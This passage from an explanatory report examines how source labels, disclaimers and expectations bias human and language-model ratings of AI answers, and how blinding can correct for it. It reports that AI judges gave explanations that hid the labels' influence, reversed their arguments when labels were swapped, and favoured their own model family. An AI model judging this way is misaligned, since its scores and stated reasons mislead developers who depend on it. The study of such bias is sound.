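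High expectations backfire only if people who start with them end up trusting the program less than people who expected little, so a shrinking advantage doesn't count. Neither this result nor the one from Morabito and colleagues, whose oversold users reportedly kept the better impression, shows such a reversal. In both cases, people judged a program over many tasks. A single glaring error in one answer could produce a stronger reaction, but these experiments didn't test that.

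Telling people how accurate a program is can also raise their trust for reasons that have little to do with the number. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people using a program to help detect deception trusted it more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that an accuracy statement had no significant effect on trust, although people trusted the program's correct predictions more than its wrong ones. A high test score on a model's launch page may therefore raise expectations only some of the time.

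Noticing errors may lower trust whatever people expected at the start. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave an image-detection program feedback trusted it less than people who only watched. Whether the program's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same made no significant difference. Giving corrections probably drew attention to the mistakes. Raters who have to mark errors in a model's answers may likewise judge it more harshly than ordinary users do.

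Confident wording in a wrong answer can backfire only if the rater discovers the error. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so such readers would seldom be disappointed. Disappointment is more likely when a program crashes, a citation turns out not to exist, or the rater knows the subject.

### Warnings and disclaimers

A warning lowers expectations without changing the answer, so researchers can use one to test how expectations affect ratings of wrong answers. For *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each question, one truthful, one with subtle inventions and one with obvious ones. For example, its answers about the colour of the sun from space were "white", "a pale violet hue" and "neon green". The study had 419 people each rate the accuracy of 18 answers, six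 of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of them saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

| | True answers | Subtle inventions | Obvious inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Effect of the warning | +0.02 | −0.16 | −0.26 |

The warning lowered the scores of false answers but barely changed those of true ones. It widened the gap in scores between true answers and subtly fabricated ones from 0.69 to 0.87, so raters became better at telling them apart, not just stricter overall. But AI labels on headlines made readers more sceptical of true and false headlines alike, perhaps because the labels don't tell people to look for errors.

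The improvement was small, even though the conditions favoured it. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so people soon had evidence that the warning was justified. The false answers also contained unusual wording, such as "surprisingly" or a reference to a closely guarded secret, which a more attentive reader could notice without knowing the facts. It is unclear whether the same warning would help with a current chatbot, whose rare errors look like the rest of its text.

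In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found that a disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people thought a chatbot was or how credible they found its answer. The 508 participants in Germany read a conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and about half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. All the information in the conversation was correct, so the result agrees with the unchanged scores for true answers in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, but it can't show whether the disclaimer would have helped people detect a mistake. Fifty-five percent of the participants failed a check on what they had read about the data sources, although excluding these participants didn't change the result.

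In a second experiment, Greussing and colleagues showed 1,059 people the same information, attributed to either a chatbot or a scientist. Credibility averaged 4.96 out of 7 for the chatbot and 5.38 for the scientist. Naming the source clearly affected how credible people found correct information, whereas a general disclaimer had not. One explanation is that most people already doubted chatbots, so they learned little from the disclaimer.

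In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) argues that disclaimers can increase trust because people take them as a sign of honesty. The evidence for this is a few written comments. The experiment had only 52 participants, none of the texts was deliberately false, and moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold made no significant difference to how much people thought it had influenced them. Participants gave the disclaimer's influence an average rating of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the design rated most influential, so they evidently couldn't report its influence accurately.

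A disclaimer that appears with every answer doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so it can improve detection only if it makes people look harder and they can recognise the error. Hedged wording that follows the model's internal confidence can help people who know nothing about the subject, because it appears more often in wrong answers. How much it helps depends on how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and on whether training towards human approval leaves the hedges in place.

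## Measuring and removing label effects when language models are compared

Suppose a company has put a model through preference training and wants to know whether people prefer the result. It shows raters one answer from the old version and one from the new, and counts how often they choose the new one. If raters can see which answer is which, the count combines two things:

observed preference = blinded preference + label effect

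If raters choose the new version 54% of the time without labels, and the label "new version" adds 10 percentage points, the company will observe 64%.

Simple addition works best when the versions are about equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label that raises a version's share of choices from 50% to 60% would raise a 90% share only to about 93%. The 10 points also come from choice experiments with "human" and "AI" labels, where the label shifted choices by between 4 and 19 points. Nobody seems to have measured how the labels "before training" and "after training" affect human choices.

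### When some raters recognise the model

Hiding the labels doesn't help with raters who can tell the versions apart anyway. Preference training can make answers longer or change their layout, and a regular user may notice. Call the blinded preference B. Suppose that a share p of raters recognise the new version, and that believing an answer comes from it shifts their preference by L points. The observed preference is then

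p × (B + L) + (1 − p) × B = B + p × L

The bias is p × L, where p is the share of raters who recognise the new version and L is the number of percentage points that recognition adds to its share of their votes. If 40% of raters recognise the new version and L is 10 points, the bias is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, and two equally good versions will split the votes 54 to 46. With about 1,200 votes, a lead of that size will usually be statistically significant, and collecting more votes will make the false lead look more certain without reducing the bias.

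The formula assumes that a guessed source affects ratings as much as a stated one. A guess may have less influence because the rater is unsure of it, or more because some raters don't believe labels. The formula also assumes that raters who recognise the model are otherwise like the rest. They are probably heavier users, who may like or dislike the new style regardless of the model's name. Some may also guess "new" because they found the answer better.

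Drug researchers have the same problem when patients work out which treatment they got. *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* repeats a recommendation to record how patients could tell, so that those who noticed an improvement can be distinguished from those who noticed a side effect. Raters could likewise report whether an output's quality or formatting led them to guess its source.

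Finally, the formula holds only if nobody guesses wrongly. If a share q of raters mistake the old version for the new one, the bias shrinks to (p − q) × L. Medical researchers estimate something close to p − q in their trials. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* (Arandjelović, 2012) describes how they ask participants which treatment they think they received and turn the answers into a blinding index. One common version is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones. If 40% of people recognise the treatment and the others guess at random, 70% will be right and 30% wrong, which gives 0.4.

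Small samples and "don't know" answers make the index unreliable. In a surgical trial with 13 people in each group, described in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, the index was 0.15 in one group and 0.31 in the other. When the undecided had to guess, the values became 0.38 and 0.08. With L at 10 points, a few people changing their answers would have raised the estimated bias in the first group from 1.5 to 3.8 points.

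In some blinded trials, nearly all participants recognise the treatment. *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'* describes an LSD trial, called "double-blind" in its title, in which only one of 18 patients mistook the drug for a placebo. But Bang (2016) found in simulations, reported in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, that imperfect blinding can still be better than none. The bias was smallest when people guessed at random or tended to believe they had received the real treatment. Similarly, raters who think both answers come from the new version of a model would favour neither.

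### How public arenas hide names

Only votes cast before Arena reveals the models' names count towards its rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. After each vote, Arena draws a new anonymous pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice side by side. Arena collects these votes for research but leaves them out of the rankings.

Arena could estimate L by comparing how often a model wins against the same opponent when names are shown and when they are hidden. The estimate would be rough, because visitors choose the named pairs themselves and may pick models they already like.

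Companies can also test unreleased models under codenames. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a score counts as stable. If the company then releases the model, the model's score remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Visitors can't have read advertising about a codename, although they may guess which company is behind it. If an unchanged model's score rose after launch, the increase could therefore reflect raised expectations, but the rival models and the visitors' requests would also have changed.

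Arena's ranking formula can also adjust for style. If visitors recognise a model by its long answers or its headings, this adjustment may remove some of the bias that comes from guessing which model wrote an answer. It may also remove credit that the model deserves, since a well-organised answer can be more useful.

### What each remedy can remove

Hiding names is only one of several remedies, and none of them removes every kind of label effect.

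| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the names | The effect of a stated label | The effect of guesses, about p × L |
| Put the same label on every output | Any advantage that one output gets from its label | Guesses, and any loss of discrimination |
| Swap the labels at random | The average label effect, which it also measures | Bias from raters who see through false labels |
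| Measure expectations beforehand | Differences in expectation that the questions capture | Differences between raters that the questions miss |
| Score answers of known correctness separately | Label effects on the measure of correctness | Label effects on ratings of tone, clarity and usefulness |

Putting the same label on both answers cancels out an acceptance shift but not a loss of discrimination. The label may also affect one model's texts more than the other's, so the result holds only for the label used.

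Swapped labels are the only remedy in the table that measures L directly. If the new version wins 64% of votes with true labels and 44% with swapped ones, the blinded preference is the average, 54%, and L is half the difference, 10 points. But this works only if raters believe the labels. Suppose 40% of them recognise the new version and ignore any label that contradicts what they see. The result with true labels is still 64%, but with swapped labels it is

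0.4 × 64 + 0.6 × 44 = 52%

The average is now 58%, 4 points too high, and half the difference is 6 points instead of 10. The bias is exactly p × L, the same as with hidden names. Swapping labels also means deceiving people. Researchers running a paid study can explain the deception afterwards, but a public website can hardly deceive its visitors.

Morabito and colleagues propose a short questionnaire about expectations as an alternative to hiding names. An analyst could then check whether people who expected more of a model also rated it higher, but expectations aren't randomly assigned. People may expect a lot from the new version because it suits their work, and adjusting for their expectations would then remove a real advantage. The questions may also make raters think about the source when they otherwise wouldn't.

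An answer key avoids these problems for questions that have a definite answer. Medical trials offer some support for relying on objective measures. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* cites a meta-analysis in which estimated treatment effects were 13% larger on average in trials without adequate blinding, with greater bias for subjective outcomes such as pain than for objective ones such as death. But the key has to come from an independent source, because the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study gave AI answers lower accuracy scores when they knew an AI had written them.

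Researchers can also use the answer key alongside human ratings to tell whether a label changes how readily raters accept answers overall or how well they distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For most comparisons, a sensible minimum is to hide the model names, ask raters to guess them after they have rated everything, and score correctness separately where possible.

### Why interactions need larger samples

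To find out whether the label "new version" makes raters overlook errors, researchers have to measure an interaction, which here is a change in the gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers. This takes far more people than measuring the label effect itself. Suppose N people each rate one answer, split evenly among the four combinations of label and correctness, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The standard errors, which measure the typical size of chance variation in an estimate, are

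label effect: 2 / √N

interaction: 4 / √N

The estimate of the interaction is less precise than the estimate of the label effect. The label effect compares the averages of two halves of the people, while the interaction compares the averages of four quarters, so each average comes from fewer people and the chance errors of all four add up.

To detect an effect four times out of five, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size. For a label effect of 0.2 standard deviations, that takes

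N = (2 × 2.8 / 0.2)² = 784 people

If the interaction is half as large, it takes

N = (4 × 2.8 / 0.1)² = 12,544 people

The rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) combines a doubled standard error, which multiplies the required sample size by four, with a halved effect, which multiplies it by four again.

The factor of 16 isn't universal, because the sample needed depends on the shape of the interaction. In an example from the statistics blog Data Colada, 100 people in two groups are enough to study an effect, but showing that a second condition weakens it by 70% takes 800 people in four groups. The blog also warns that researchers often claim an interaction because one effect is significant and the other isn't, which doesn't show that the two effects differ.

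A study needs fewer people if each person gives several ratings. *Label Over Logic?* calculated that 470 people would give a 95% chance of detecting a small interaction. Each person rated both sound and fallacious comments, so a rater's general strictness did not affect the difference between their ratings of the two kinds. However, adding raters cannot make up for having too few texts, because a label may affect the ratings of each text differently.

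### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to score answers, because models are faster and cheaper. The developer gives the judging model the text and some instructions, and it returns a score or a choice. The developer can easily hide source names from the model by leaving them out. When researchers included them, some judging models reacted more strongly than people did.

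In *The human-authorship halo*, 13 models chose between the same literary passages as the human readers. They chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The two labelled results differ by 34.3 points, which makes L about 17 points for the models. The difference for people was 13.7 points. Every model showed a larger effect than the human average, and the effect persisted when the labels read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human".

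The judges' explanations did not reveal this influence. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's passages against Queneau's, and swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. Their arguments usually reversed too. One model praised the phonetic spelling in the Cockney passage for its "deep commitment" when the passage was labeled as human-written, while another called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as AI-written.

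In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two explanations or two stories, all written by people. They labelled one text in each pair as new (2025) and the other as old (1950). Neither model mentioned the labels when explaining its choices. The table shows how often each model chose the first text.

| Judge and texts | First text "new" | First text "old" | Difference in points |
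|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% | 4 |

These labels gave the age of the text, so the results don't show how a judge would react to the label "newer model". Preferring a recent explanation is also partly reasonable, because one from 1950 may be out of date. Each percentage comes from 100 pairs, so a difference of 4 points is a net change of four choices.

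Model names have also affected judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each chose the best of three blog posts, one by each model. Posts tended to get more votes when labelled "Claude" and fewer when labelled "Gemini". Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels and 18.5% when they were labelled "Gemini". Ratings of qualities such as coherence changed by at most 12 points out of 100. The posts covered only ten titles, so these figures are weak evidence of how the names would affect other comparisons.

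A language model that judges work labelled with its own name may be responding to the name's reputation or to the claim that the work is its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the names to separate these effects. Ten models rated sets of plot ingredients labelled either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, whichever model had made the selection. For research proposals, it raised the overall score by only 0.20 points out of 10 and lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12.

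Newer judges still react to labels, but less predictably. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10, changing only the file name, for example to "Document_from_Claude". The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points, but one document's score changed by up to 0.85 with the name. Compared with a neutral file name, a rival model's name raised Sonnet's score for an article on chess by 0.77 and lowered its score for a teaching assignment by 0.11. Averaging over many texts can hide such effects, which matter when a decision about a single document depends on a judge's score.

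Two other experiments found label effects on judgments of information and opinion. All eight models tested by Sun and colleagues gave health answers higher trust scores under a human label than under an AI label, as people did. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed with one another when no source was shown, but agreed less when one was. All four gave a statement lower scores when it was attributed to a Chinese person.

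The fallacy experiment had a very different result. *Label Over Logic?* gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same news comments and labels as its human participants. The statistic for the labels' effect on discrimination was 97.14 for people and 1.22 for the models, and it would be about 1 if labels had no effect.

This doesn't make the models better judges. Gemini scored sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 points higher and Claude 0.66. The gap was 1.47 for people who saw no label and 0.42 for those who saw the label "human". People may spread their scores more widely than models do, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that hiding the label could improve ratings more than replacing human raters with models would.

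### Why the judges' results disagree

Improvements in the models can't fully explain the difference. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were judges in both the fallacy and health experiments. Labels didn't affect Gemini 2.5 Flash when it judged fallacies, but in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" moved its choices between stories by 22 points.

The question put to the judge probably matters more. A fallacy is visible in the comment, whereas literary style is partly a matter of taste, and the source is arguably relevant to whether a health answer deserves trust. The lipogram, a text meant to avoid the letter "e", seems to contradict this. Anyone can check it for the letter, yet the judges chose GPT-4's failed attempt in 11 of 38 runs when it was labelled AI and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled human. But the judges may have been unable to apply the rule,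 because language models are often poor at tasks involving single letters, and GPT-4o Mini even praised the text for leaving out the "e".

Asking for a choice may also enlarge the effect, since the judge sees two contrasting labels at once. That would fit the blog post results, where labels moved votes by up to 50 points but ratings by no more than 12. The contrast can't be the only cause of label effects, because the health experiment found one when people rated single answers.

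Both *The human-authorship halo* and Sun and colleagues suggest that model judges may pick up the bias through preference training, because human raters favour work labelled "human". This is plausible but untested, and models could also learn the bias from the ordinary text they are trained on. Testing the same model with swapped labels before and after preference training would help separate the two explanations.

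Model judges can favour or penalise texts from their own model family even when every label is hidden. When Popov had the three judges score 90 unlabelled model texts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored their own families' texts 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower. Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference without labels, perhaps because their plot ingredients all came from a shared list and had no recognisable style. A company that uses its old model to judge its new one may therefore get a biased result even without labels.

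Checking a judge for such biases is at least cheap. Popov's first experiment collected 10,944 scores for about $36, so a developer can afford to test every label on every text, including interactions that would take thousands of human raters to measure. The results apply only to the judge tested, since Popov's three judges differed even in whether an AI label raised or lowered the documents' average score.
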